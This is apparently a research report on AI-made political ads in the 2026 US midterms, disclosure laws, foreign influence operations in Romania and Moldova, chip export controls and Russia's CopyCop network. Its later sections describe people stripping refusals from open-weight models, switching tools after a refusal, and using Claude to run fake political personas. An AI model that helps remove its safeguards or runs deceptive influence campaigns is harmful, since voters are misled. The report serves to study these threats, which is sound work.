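The project warns that all its totals are too low. Michael Franz, one of its directors, said in May that its staff could catch obvious deepfakes, such as an ad that showed a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, but missed subtler uses of AI. Official records don't fill the gap, because a federal spending filing names the sponsor, the payee and the target but has no entry for whether AI made the ad. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites one such filing, which lists $92,187.50 spent against Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan.

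The method also means the table probably understates the share of ads without a notice, because ads with one can be found by searching for the notice, while the rest turn up only if a reporter or coder spots them. For the same reason, the apparent decline in labelling between May and September may not be real. The project's coders had only just started work in May, and they would have found more unlabelled ads as they caught up.

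In the September count, unlabelled ads made up 69 percent of the total but 78 percent of the spending, which is harder to explain that way. Sponsors spent an average of roughly $550,000 on each unlabelled ad and $350,000 on each labelled one. Those with large budgets may have left the label off because they thought it would weaken the ad, or more of them may have been advertising in states that don't require one. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

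Not every unlabelled ad is deceptive. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, the count includes ads that use AI in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, as well as ads that show opponents saying things they never said. The first kind matters little to voters. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) found in June that sponsors were using AI almost exclusively in attack ads, though reporters are more likely to notice an attack than a synthetic handshake.

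Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republicans dominate the count because their party's leaders are more favourable to AI, which makes their voters more tolerant of it. A survey of political consultants also found more daily AI use among Republicans. Any comparison of states with different laws would have to allow for this party difference, since a state may have few AI ads simply because Republicans spent little there.

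### Four ads and four kinds of rule

An American sponsor can often leave an AI notice off an ad without breaking the law. No federal statute requires one, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* describes state laws that differ in what they cover. The ad may run in a state without a rule or before the period when the rule applies, or it may be too unrealistic to count as deceptive. Federal campaign finance law overrides state law in the areas it covers, so a sponsor in a federal race can also argue that it overrides a state's notice requirement.

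AI ads ran in the Kansas Senate race and a Missouri House race, and neither state requires sponsors to tell voters that an ad uses AI, according to *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026). Georgia had no such rule either when Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, ran AI ads about the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff. This was not avoidance, because Georgia had no rule to avoid. A donor who reaches a contribution limit can send the money elsewhere, but a super PAC that wants to defeat Ossoff has to advertise in Georgia, whatever the state's law.

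New York does have a rule, and Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, appears to have ignored it. His campaign released a 43-second video in which synthetic versions of New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Governor Kathy Hochul walk through a park, having a conversation that makes both look bad. A voiceover calls Hochul a "political delusion pill". Small text throughout says that Blakeman's campaign paid for the video, but nothing in it mentions AI, according to the Associated Press article *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. Blakeman's campaign did not immediately respond to the reporter.

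If the complaint is right, Blakeman broke the rule rather than finding a way around it. He openly took responsibility for the ad, whereas a campaign that wanted to hide its part in a deepfake could have left it to a friendly super PAC or an anonymous account. He may have thought that nobody would mistake the conversation for a real one, or that the penalty would be too small or too late to matter.

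In Michigan, the outside group Front Line Action put the required notice on its AI advertising, as Aric Nesbitt's campaign for governor had done. This is modest evidence that a notice rule can get outside groups, as well as candidates, to comply. A campaign can't avoid the notice by passing an ad to an outside group if the group has to add the same words.

Minnesota's ban was a harder test for a super PAC's AI ad showing Peggy Flanagan, the state's Democratic lieutenant governor, who was running for the Senate. To convict anyone, a prosecutor would have to prove, among other things, that the ad was realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe and that whoever shared it knew it was fake or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The super PAC would have trouble arguing that the ad ran outside the periods the ban covers, since those before the party convention, the primary and the general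 election together cover much of an election year. It could rely on a clear label, because the Eighth Circuit has read the law as not covering videos that no reasonable viewer would take as fact.

Minnesota's harshest penalty, which strips state and local candidates of their nomination or office, would not apply to the super PAC. The people who run it could still face prosecution, and Flanagan could ask a court for an injunction. Even so, a campaign would have more to lose by publishing a deepfake than an allied group would.

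### Do synthetic attacks move to outside groups?

The hydraulic claim predicts that if the law or public opinion deters candidates from using deepfakes, super PACs and other outsiders will make more of them. Wesleyan's counts of AI ads can't test this because they are broken down by party, not by whether a candidate, a party committee or an outside group paid. The project does record the type of sponsor in its tables of ordinary advertising, so it could probably do the same for AI ads.

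If state limits on candidates' use of AI were pushing AI ads to outside groups, those groups' share of AI ads would be clearly higher than their share of other ads, and the gap would be wider in states with limits than in states without them. Outside groups paid for almost 62 percent of all Senate advertising by 10 May, so if they also paid for about 62 percent of the AI ads in those races, that would only show that they buy most ads of every kind.

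The Texas Senate race is the best single case because an outside group, a party committee and an opposing campaign all made deepfakes of the same candidate, the Democrat James Talarico. The outside group, Citizens for Sanity, paid six figures for an ad campaign that included a deepfake of him in a dress, singing a 15-second parody of "Favorite Things" about transgender people. The Republican Party's Senate committee released its own deepfake of Talarico with a small label reading "AI-generated", The Express Tribune reported in May. Then the campaign of his opponent, Ken Paxton, published an ad in which a synthetic Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue about God and gender.

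Texas bans election deepfakes only in the 30 days before a vote, but within that period the ban applies to every sponsor. Breaking it is a Class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail. Super PACs, consultants and paid creators could all avoid the ban by running deepfakes earlier. PolitiFact found that most of Citizens for Sanity's AI ads were still on its X profile on 22 June, more than three months before the ban would begin, and that they had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that much of the damage would already have happened by the time the ban applied.

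Paxton's campaign posted its ad on X in early September, nearly four weeks before the ban took effect on 4 October, and Rogelberg's article linked to the post on 21 October. A Texas court would have to decide whether leaving an old video online counts as publishing it during the ban, and a campaign can easily take that risk. Talarico responded that, as a legislator, he had tried to ban such videos. In 2025 the Texas House passed a bill requiring a notice on altered media in political advertising, but it died in the Senate.

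In Texas and New York, at least, candidates ran AI ads themselves instead of leaving them to outside groups. Television law gives candidates one reason to do so. Federal law forbids broadcast stations to censor an ad that includes a candidate's own voice or picture, and in return protects the stations from being sued over it. Stations may refuse an outside group's ad, and can be sued if they run one that defames someone. A candidate can therefore get a misleading synthetic attack on the air more easily than a super PAC can.

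This is the reverse of the rules on money, which limit gifts to candidates but not to super PACs. Two races and a handful of ads are too few to rule out that AI attack ads have moved to outsiders somewhere. But there seems to be little pressure to move them, since few states punish candidates more heavily than anyone else.

### Consultants

Consultants make many of these ads, whoever pays for them. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier, and nearly half used them several times a day. Much of this use is for scripts, fundraising emails, data analysis and voiceovers, which the deepfake laws mostly don't cover.

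A notice law that binds only the sponsor leaves the consultant with little personal risk, although the consultant usually knows best how the ad was made. Consultants can also act without the sponsor. The consultant behind the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire in 2024 was working for a rival candidate, whose campaign said it knew nothing about them. The American Association of Political Consultants condemned deceptive deepfakes in 2023, but a trade association can do little to a consultant who isn't a member.

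Its members also have commercial reasons to be careful. In an October 2026 survey by the association's foundation, 95 percent of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something she never said, and 84 percent objected to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. Campaigns kept making such ads, either because they thought the attacks worked despite the disapproval or because they expected that many viewers would not notice.

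### Paid creators and unpaid supporters

Political advertisers increasingly pay people with large online followings to post in their own voice. Federal rules require a "paid for by" notice on ads that a committee pays to place on somebody else's website or app. The FEC considered extending this requirement to content that a committee pays someone to promote, but left it out when it updated the rules in 2022. A campaign must still report the payment, though its report may list only the marketing firm that hired the creator. Nonprofits can pay creators too. In 2025 Wired reported that a programme called Chorus, with money from a Democratic-aligned 501(c)(4), was offering liberal creators up to $8,000 a month on terms that restricted what they could say about the funding. Chorus said the creators kept control of what they posted.

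States have started to fill this gap. Since 2024, California has required people to disclose in their online posts when a political committee is paying them to support or oppose a candidate. The Texas Ethics Commission adopted a similar requirement in 2024, after the Texas Tribune reported that a company was recruiting young influencers to defend Paxton during his 2023 impeachment. Both rules cover payment rather than AI, but they also help with AI content. If a committee had paid Charlie Curran for the Batman video of Spencer Pratt, California law would have required Curran to disclose the payment, and that disclosure would have exposed the committee to the state's AI labelling law.

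Enforcing these rules depends on evidence of payment. A broadcaster's public file records each purchase, but no one keeps an equivalent record of what a campaign or nonprofit pays a creator. A regulator who suspects a hidden payment has to get bank records or persuade someone to talk, as in a straw donor case.

These rules don't apply to unpaid supporters. Under a 2006 FEC rule, what a person does online without pay does not count as a contribution to a federal candidate, even if the person coordinates it with the campaign. That was reasonable when volunteers mostly wrote blog posts and forwarded emails. A polished attack video then needed actors, a crew and a budget, so the contribution limits would usually have applied to it. With AI, a volunteer can now make one alone for a few dollars, at the campaign's request, and the limits still don't apply, which in effect lets supporters give candidates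 more valuable help than before.

Some of these supporters earn money from the videos without any campaign's involvement, because platforms such as X share advertising revenue with accounts that have large audiences. A rule based on who sponsors a video misses these supporters, even though they are making political deepfakes for profit.

The Texas bill that died in 2025 would have applied to candidates, officeholders, committees and people who spent more than $100 on political advertising, so a volunteer who spent nothing could still have posted without a notice. Minnesota's ban covers volunteers and anyone who passes a deepfake on. That closes the gap, but an ordinary person can then commit a crime by reposting a video, and a law that broad is more likely to fail in court, as California's did. A rule that binds candidates who repost supporters' videos would fall between the two. It would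 have applied to Pratt without restricting Curran, and a candidate who reposts a video to his own followers can't easily claim that it has nothing to do with him.

### Complaints and the calendar

Complaints about AI ads had produced little by the autumn. Blakeman's case was still only an allegation when Goldin's article appeared on 25 September, at least three weeks after the state party complained and 39 days before the vote. California's regulator had issued no formal violations by May, and the FEC still had no quorum.

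A court can act on a sponsor's challenge to a rule faster than an agency acts on a rival's complaint about an ad. In Montana, a political committee won an order in September, well before election day, that stopped officials from enforcing the state's AI law against it. A committee challenging a law can ask a judge to act at once because its right to speak is at stake. An agency must establish who made the ad, how they made it and whether the law covers it, and it is not required to finish before the vote. Even a quick finding against Blakeman could not have reached everyone who had already watched the video.

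### What AI notices do to viewers

Experiments suggest that AI notices only partly achieve legislators' goal of leading viewers to discount what they see. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed more than 7,000 Americans social media posts with various labels. Every label made people less likely to believe the post's claim, but a label disclosing only that AI had made the content did little to change whether people said they would share or react to it. Most state notices likewise describe how an ad was made, not whether it is false.

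A notice may also fail to undo the effect of a convincing video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some were first warned that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but even people who believed the warning still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. The three experiments were small, with at most a few hundred people each, and the person confessing was a stranger. Voters already have opinions about most candidates, so a fake might move them less. Ridout nevertheless thinks that viewers who know a political ad is synthetic can still absorb the misinformation in it.

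Labels seem to affect written arguments even less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave about 1,600 Americans short messages about public policy. Most of those told that AI had written the message believed the label, but the message changed their views as much as it did without the label. This is less troubling than the video result, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, while a fake confession is false evidence.

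In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, New York University researchers tested political ads with AI labels worded like those state laws require. Many participants did not notice the label. Overall, it lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who made the ad, and in attack ads it did not help the candidate under attack. So such labels may deter campaigns from using AI but fail to protect the people the ads depict.

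If an AI notice mainly hurts the sponsor's reputation, the rule will be weakest against outside groups. A candidate who looks dishonest may lose votes, but a super PAC unknown to voters isn't on the ballot and can use a different name next time. Ridout, Franz and Fowler found in 2015 that attacks from unknown groups worked better than attacks from candidates. Requiring the same notice from both could widen that advantage. Nobody has yet published an experiment that varies the sponsor and the AI notice together, and Wesleyan's ads would supply plenty of material for one.

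## Foreign AI tools and operators outside a regulator's reach

State deepfake bans and notice requirements for AI ads depend on officials being able to find and punish whoever made an ad. Officials can usually do this with a campaign or a super PAC, which has a treasurer and a bank account, but they are much less likely to manage it with a software company in Shenzhen or a network of paid accounts run from Moscow. Concerns about "offshore" AI usually involve one of three arrangements, and the law fails at a different point in each.

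| Arrangement | What fails | What a regulator can still reach | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic campaign uses an AI tool hosted abroad | Evidence, because the provider can ignore requests for records | The campaign, app stores, the provider's local representative | Only a forecast, as a way to escape a rule |
| A domestic client hires a contractor abroad | Evidence of who ordered the work, and penalties for the contractor | The client and the payment | Good for the contractors, poor for their clients |
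| A foreign state or business acts for itself | Jurisdiction in practice, because police cannot arrest the organisers | Platforms, local recruits, money spent inside the country | Strong in Moldova, disputed in Romania |

### Campaigns that use foreign tools

If a candidate in Minnesota shares a deepfake that his staff made with a Chinese video generator, Minnesota's ban still applies because it covers anyone who shares the video. California's AB 2355 also covers a committee regardless of the software it used. The tool's location affects only what investigators can prove. A prosecutor can subpoena an American provider for the account, the prompts and the dates, but a provider with no American office can ignore the subpoena. The prosecutor would then need the campaign's own files or a staff member willing to talk.

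Using a foreign AI tool helps a campaign avoid only the rules that bind the provider. Many of these are the providers' own terms of use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has listed political campaigning, lobbying and election interference among its prohibited uses since October 2025. Anthropic used to ban campaign content in general, but in September 2025 narrowed the ban to uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target particular voters. Midjourney, an American image generator, forbids images for political campaigns.

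Chinese video tools also have strict filters, but these target topics that are politically sensitive in China. In 2024 the news site TechCrunch found that Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, refused prompts about Xi Jinping and the Tiananmen Square protests. Such filters would do little to protect candidates in US elections.

The American bans are also weaker than they look. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked OpenAI's video generator Sora to illustrate 20 false claims, and it produced convincing videos for 16. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services in March 2025 and found that four checked a speaker's consent with little more than a tick-box. Neither audit tested American and foreign generators on identical political prompts, but the results suggest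 why campaigns have had little reason to go abroad, since American tools will often make what they want. Most political consultants already use AI every week, whatever the terms of use may say about campaigning.

According to OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user returned and asked it to edit a status report on the campaign, which suggests that the work had gone ahead with other tools. A campaign consultant could switch tools just as easily, and outsiders would probably never know, because spending reports do not record which software made an ad.

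Governments have some power over foreign providers that want local customers. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, about its handling of Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it appointed a local representative, suspended new downloads in February 2025 and resumed them in April after making changes. People in Korea could still use its website during the suspension.

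A local representative gives a court someone to fine. When X refused to name one in Brazil in 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes blocked the platform. X returned about five weeks later, after appointing a representative and paying 28.6 million reais (roughly $5 million) in fines. X had reason to comply because Brazil is one of its larger markets, but the maker of a small video tool with a few hundred Brazilian customers could stop serving Brazil instead.

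California's AI Transparency Act applies to any AI generator that has more than a million monthly users and is available in California, even if the provider is based abroad. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. The law's wording solves the problem of jurisdiction, but not the problem of collecting penalties from a company with no assets in the United States.

### Contractors abroad

The ban on foreign money stops foreigners from funding American election spending or making decisions about it, but a campaign may lawfully buy services from a foreign firm. Campaigns must report whom they pay, but if an American consultant subcontracts the work, the filing may show only the consultant. A regulator who identifies the client can punish it as if it had done the work itself, so a distant contractor appeals to a client who wants to break a rule mainly because the two are hard to connect.

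AI companies can see the contractors who use their tools much better than the clients who hire them. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote the comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply. The operation ran at least four campaigns, apparently for different clients in different countries. Anthropic thought the work resembled state-backed campaigns but could not confirm that a state was behind it. None of the content went viral, although the personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts.

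In June 2025, OpenAI reported that Comm&Sense, a marketing company in Manila, had used ChatGPT to write short TikTok and Facebook comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos and criticising Vice President Sara Duterte. The firm was in the same country as its audience, so Philippine officials could have questioned it and searched its accounts. OpenAI had no such powers and did not establish who the client was.

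Payments and insiders' accounts are better evidence of who the client is. In May 2024 OpenAI and Meta attributed a network of fake accounts to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. The following month the New York Times, citing officials and documents, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for the campaign, which was aimed partly at American lawmakers.

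Contractors can hire other contractors. Before Moldova's 2025 election, a pro-Russian outlet called Restmedia paid "engagement farms" in Africa to promote its stories through verified accounts on X, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Moldova's election faces AI-driven disinformation from Russia*. Researchers traced the outlet to Russia through its internet addresses and website metadata. The people running the farms may not have known or cared whom they were working for.

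Foreign firms sell AI-assisted influence, some of them to political clients, but the 2025 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI did not name an American campaign as a client of one. American campaigns may eventually hire such firms to get around deepfake laws, but they have little reason to under the present laws. A campaign can avoid Texas's ban, for example, by posting its video in early September.

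### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist friendly to Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 with about 23 percent of the vote, after polling at 3 percent two weeks earlier. On 4 December the government released intelligence files alleging, according to RFE/RL, that a "state actor" had probably organised a campaign for him involving about 25,000 TikTok accounts and paid influencers. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote.

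The strongest evidence concerns money spent by Bogdan Peschir, a cryptocurrency trader from Brașov who lives in Romania. He was one of the biggest givers of "gifts" on TikTok, which are animations that viewers buy and recipients can turn into cash. Prosecutors say he gave more than 250 Romanian influencers almost $900,000 in ten months, including $381,000 to accounts supporting Georgescu in the last 31 days, as Weinglass (2026) reported in *A Romanian Presidential Election Intervened by Crypto Traders*. Peschir says that he spent his own money, that nobody directed him, and that he also gave to supporters of other candidates. Influencers asked him for money in return for campaigning, but he told one of them, "There is no plan to pay anyone," so his messages fit either account.

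VSquare, an investigative outlet, reports that prosecutors accused Peschir of 265 counts of bribing voters, while Weinglass wrote in February 2026 that they had not formally charged him. The two accounts may describe different stages of Romanian procedure. None of the charges VSquare lists against Georgescu concerns the TikTok campaign.

The evidence for the 25,000 accounts is weaker. A Romanian telecoms regulator said they had been inactive until two weeks before the vote and had imitated ordinary phones. TikTok told the European Commission that it had neither found such a network nor seen evidence of one. That statement was published in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by Republican staff who regard European platform rules as censorship. *FAKE NEWS*, from the Romanian fact-checking site Veridica, fairly calls the report a political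 statement. TikTok's denial still deserves some weight, but the company had a motive for making it, since the Commission was about to investigate it over this election. That investigation was still open in February 2026, according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026).

Some of the money came from another Romanian party, the National Liberals. According to December 2024 reports based on tax records, the party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The party said others had hijacked its campaign.

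Romania's general prosecutor nevertheless blamed Russia in September 2025. He cited a flood of AI-generated messages and four companies with clear Russian links that had targeted Romanians during the campaign, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). President Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025 after the authorities barred Georgescu, agreed. But Dan has admitted that investigators do not know who designed the strategy and know little about where the money came from. There is good evidence that Russia was active in Romania, but not that it ran and paid for Georgescu's rise.

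The annulment did not depend on that question. In November 2026 Dan's office restated the court's three grounds, as Mazilu (2026) reported in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment of the 2024 elections*: opaque funding and opaque use of algorithms had given one candidate an advantage, election advertising had not been labelled, and that candidate had declared no spending despite enormous exposure. Three days later Dan said in Brussels that the court had not annulled the vote over Russian influence. Within hours he clarified that Russia had still tried to manipulate it, according to Elbers (2026) in *2024*, a newsletter on Romanian politics.

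Ordinary campaign finance and labelling rules thus gave the court a way to act when nobody could prove who was behind the campaign. But millions of people lost their votes over breaches that would normally lead to a fine, and two years later Romanians still disagree about whether the court was right. Dan's office concedes that the court's evidence was incomplete because there was no time to check it properly, though it says later checks confirmed the evidence.

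### Moldova in 2025

The evidence of who was responsible is much stronger in neighbouring Moldova, partly because journalists joined the operation. Before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter and 34 other recruits attended secret online seminars. The organisers promised them money and taught them to write posts that looked spontaneous, including with ChatGPT, according to UNN's *Russian fake news network wants to influence Moldovan elections*. The Russian sponsor was recruiting Moldovans to use an American tool, whereas most warnings about offshore AI are about domestic campaigns using foreign tools.

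The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of an American think tank, had been following the same operation and counted more than 55 million TikTok views since January, according to Moldova Live's *BBC Uncovers Russian-Funded Network Paying Moldovans to Spread Disinformation Before Elections*. That is more than 20 for every person in Moldova, although some viewers were surely bots or people abroad. The network had links to Ilan Shor, a Moldovan oligarch who fled the country. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova's Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) identified 212 accounts that had published 8,514 posts by early June, some with AI-generated text, images or profile pictures.

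TikTok broke up five networks with at least 7,593 accounts in August and September, Radio Moldova reported. The networks promoted pro-Russian politicians and attacked the government. *What You Need to Know About the Election in Moldova*, from the European fact-checking network EDMO, puts Russia's total spending on the interference at an estimated €100 million and says an app called Taito paid more than 130,000 Moldovans for anti-EU activities. Much of the spending had nothing to do with AI. *A Vote at the Fault Line of Europe* (Martinescu, 2026) warns against explaining the interference by online propaganda alone.

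Moldova could not arrest Shor or his backers, so it acted against targets inside the country. Police carried out more than 250 raids and made 74 arrests after the undercover reports appeared, according to the newsletter Debrief. EDMO's *Republic of Moldova two days before the elections* (2025) reports that the authorities also blocked more than 100 websites and excluded parties from the election. The courts moved more slowly. In January 2026, one convicted a man over payments made around the 2024 vote and fined him 50,000 lei, roughly $3,000, according to case records published by CRJM, a Moldovan legal group.

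The governing pro-European party kept its majority, though it might have done so without the countermeasures. Excluding parties days before a vote is a drastic step, even with good evidence of covert funding, and American courts would be very unlikely to allow it.

Removing accounts had only a brief effect. *End of election campaign on TikTok*, by the Moldovan journalism centre CJI, found that blocked channels and bloggers soon reappeared under new names. In 2026, another set of accounts used AI-generated videos to urge Moldovans to protest against the government. Some posts disappeared after police and reporters exposed the network, but DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) could not determine whether TikTok or the operators had removed them.

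### A territorial rule that changed: rented chips

American export controls recently had a similar problem. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese AI lab could still rent time on the same chips in a data centre in another country, where they had arrived legally, and use them over the internet.

The US government closed this gap in stages. It had required licences since 2023 for chips going to companies headquartered in China, and in May 2026 it confirmed that this covered their subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips from others. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export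 controls, said the rule aims to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its calculations), or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across them. The rule also applies if the owner of the chips later changes how it uses them, and data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to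 obtain a licence.

It is unclear whether all the earlier rentals were legal. The new rule asserts that some past arrangements were already restricted, but Morrison Foerster calls this contestable. It is too early to know how much the rule will achieve. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected its major releases to take twice as long if it lost overseas access entirely. But a Chinese company could still hide behind a shell company, as American donors do, and the rule covers an exporter only if it knows who the customer is.

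The rule shares some features with the more durable campaign finance rules. It depends on the location of a customer's parent company, which is harder to change than the location of a server. It also puts the duty on businesses that want to keep buying American chips.

An election rule could copy part of this by applying to ads shown to a local audience, regardless of the sponsor's tools or location, and by putting duties on platforms that need local advertisers. The EU's advertising regulation already covers political ads shown to people in the EU by sponsors elsewhere. But export controls have force because American companies and their allies control the supply of the best chips, whereas a regulator who cuts off one video generator leaves many others available. The November rule also formally withdrew a control on exporting the trained weights of some AI models. The government had announced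 that control in January 2025 and said four months later that it would not enforce it.

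## Open-weight models and labels that can be removed

A regulator can cut off a foreign AI service, but this does not stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded, because their copies run without the developer's help or knowledge.

### What the developer gives up

When someone uses a hosted service such as ChatGPT, each request passes through the company's servers. The company knows which account sent it, and can keep a record, block the request or close the account. If a safeguard proves weak, the company can fix it for every user at once.

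A model on the user's own machine needs no account, and only the user can log what it does. Its developer may have trained it to refuse some requests, but other people can train those refusals away, and many share versions they call uncensored. The developer also can't recall copies that people have downloaded. In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech generator that can imitate a person's voice. It took the code down within about two weeks, saying people had used it in unintended ways, but copies stayed online.

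*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI disrupted Russian and Iranian operations that had used ChatGPT and fictitious journalists to plant propaganda in news outlets around the world. OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, the first it has classed as high-impact. The propaganda reached the press despite OpenAI's monitoring, but the company could still end the operations' use of ChatGPT and tell the public about them. It could have done neither if the operations had run a downloaded open-weight model.

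Some users of open-weight models can still be identified. The largest models need servers that few people own, so most users rent them from a cloud company that knows who is paying. But small text models and many image and voice generators run on a good gaming computer, so their users don't need a cloud company.

### CopyCop's move to its own servers

The best-documented case of political propagandists running their own models is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia, runs at least part of it. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, reported that the network used AI to copy, translate and slant articles from mainstream news outlets.

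A year later, Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concluded that the network was probably running uncensored versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model family, on its own servers instead of using Western AI services. Dougan had complained at a Moscow round table that "there are no very good models" for amplifying Russian news. He mentioned an uncensored Llama model and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train on. A login page for software commonly used with self-hosted models appeared at a web address linked to him. In an interview with French media, he showed a script that called a program for running models locally.

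Recorded Future has good evidence that Dougan hosted his own models, but weaker evidence of which ones. In February 2025, one of the fake American sites published an article that still contained the model's remarks, including that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model with a similar cutoff and picked the two most popular uncensored versions, but models often misstate their cutoff. The report also refers to Llama 3 in one passage and Llama 3.1 in another. In its key findings, Recorded Future says it "identified" two models that are likely in use, but in the body of the report it says only that one of them is "potentially" in use.

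Recorded Future has a commercial reason to make such threats look serious, and it lists its own products first among its recommended countermeasures. But the US Treasury had reached a similar conclusion in December 2024, when it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that works with Dougan. The Treasury said the centre had built its own AI server, with support from Russian military intelligence (the GRU), to avoid foreign hosts that would block it.

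In November 2026 hackers published files from Dougan's computers, and he told NewsGuard they were genuine. CORRECTIV, a German investigative outlet, checked samples of the files, which its source said were incomplete. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) describes a program Dougan wrote to mass-produce articles with AI. According to *CORRECTIV* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the German fact-checking site Faktenfackel, the program filled more than 40 websites, and the saved instructions were for the model to write as a "pro-Russian journalist".

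The files also show that Dougan used other companies' models alongside those he hosted himself. *Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that he used Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, but not when. Claude suggested natural-sounding wording for a planned website aimed at French speakers. Dougan told Claude in one request that he was publishing 43,000 articles a month, a figure nobody has verified. A propagandist may need an uncensored model only for tasks that a hosted service would refuse.

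### Who is behind it, and how far it reaches

Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian disinformation campaign, as the same network. NewsGuard describes Dougan's work as one part of Storm-1516, which fits the leaked files better. Faktenfackel notes that the files contain no concrete trace of him in the campaign against Germany's 2025 election, although the German government blames the Center for Geopolitical Expertise for that campaign.

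The link to Russian military intelligence is probable but not proved. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, reports that the centre financed Dougan and that an associate there, Yuri Khoroshevsky, sent him proof of payments for running his fake websites. The claim that Khoroshevsky works for the GRU comes from a Washington Post report, not from the payment records. Dougan says he advises the centre and never took money from anyone called Yuri. France's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) reports only that a Russian intelligence service "potentially" coordinates Storm-1516. According to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), the French agency VIGINUM corroborated the suspected officer's links to the operation but could not confirm his direct involvement.

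Recorded Future says the network set up more than 300 websites in the first part of 2025, though its figures (at least 200 new sites, plus 94 aimed at Germany) add up to slightly fewer. Few of the sites seem to have had an audience. Of the 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried an original fabricated story or been mentioned on social media. The network was cheap to run. Dougan complained in 2025 about a budget of roughly $3,000 a month, and *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes him as nearly broke.

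The AI-written articles mostly serve to make a site look like a working newspaper until the operators use it to publish a forged document or a fake whistleblower's video, which friendly influencers then spread. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found limited social media amplification of the AI-generated content in 2024. The company had reported a month earlier that the network's significant engagement came from targeted, human-written stories.

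Those targeted stories have spread widely. NewsGuard counted 12 false Storm-1516 claims about France and Germany in the first half of 2025, with 97 million views, and 18 in the second half, with 147 million. Only one claim that year targeted the United States, compared with 11 in 2024. These view counts can include bots and repeat visits, and they don't show that anyone changed their vote. VIGINUM has linked at least 20 of Storm-1516's operations to national elections, according to EDMO's *Storm 1516 the pro Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*.

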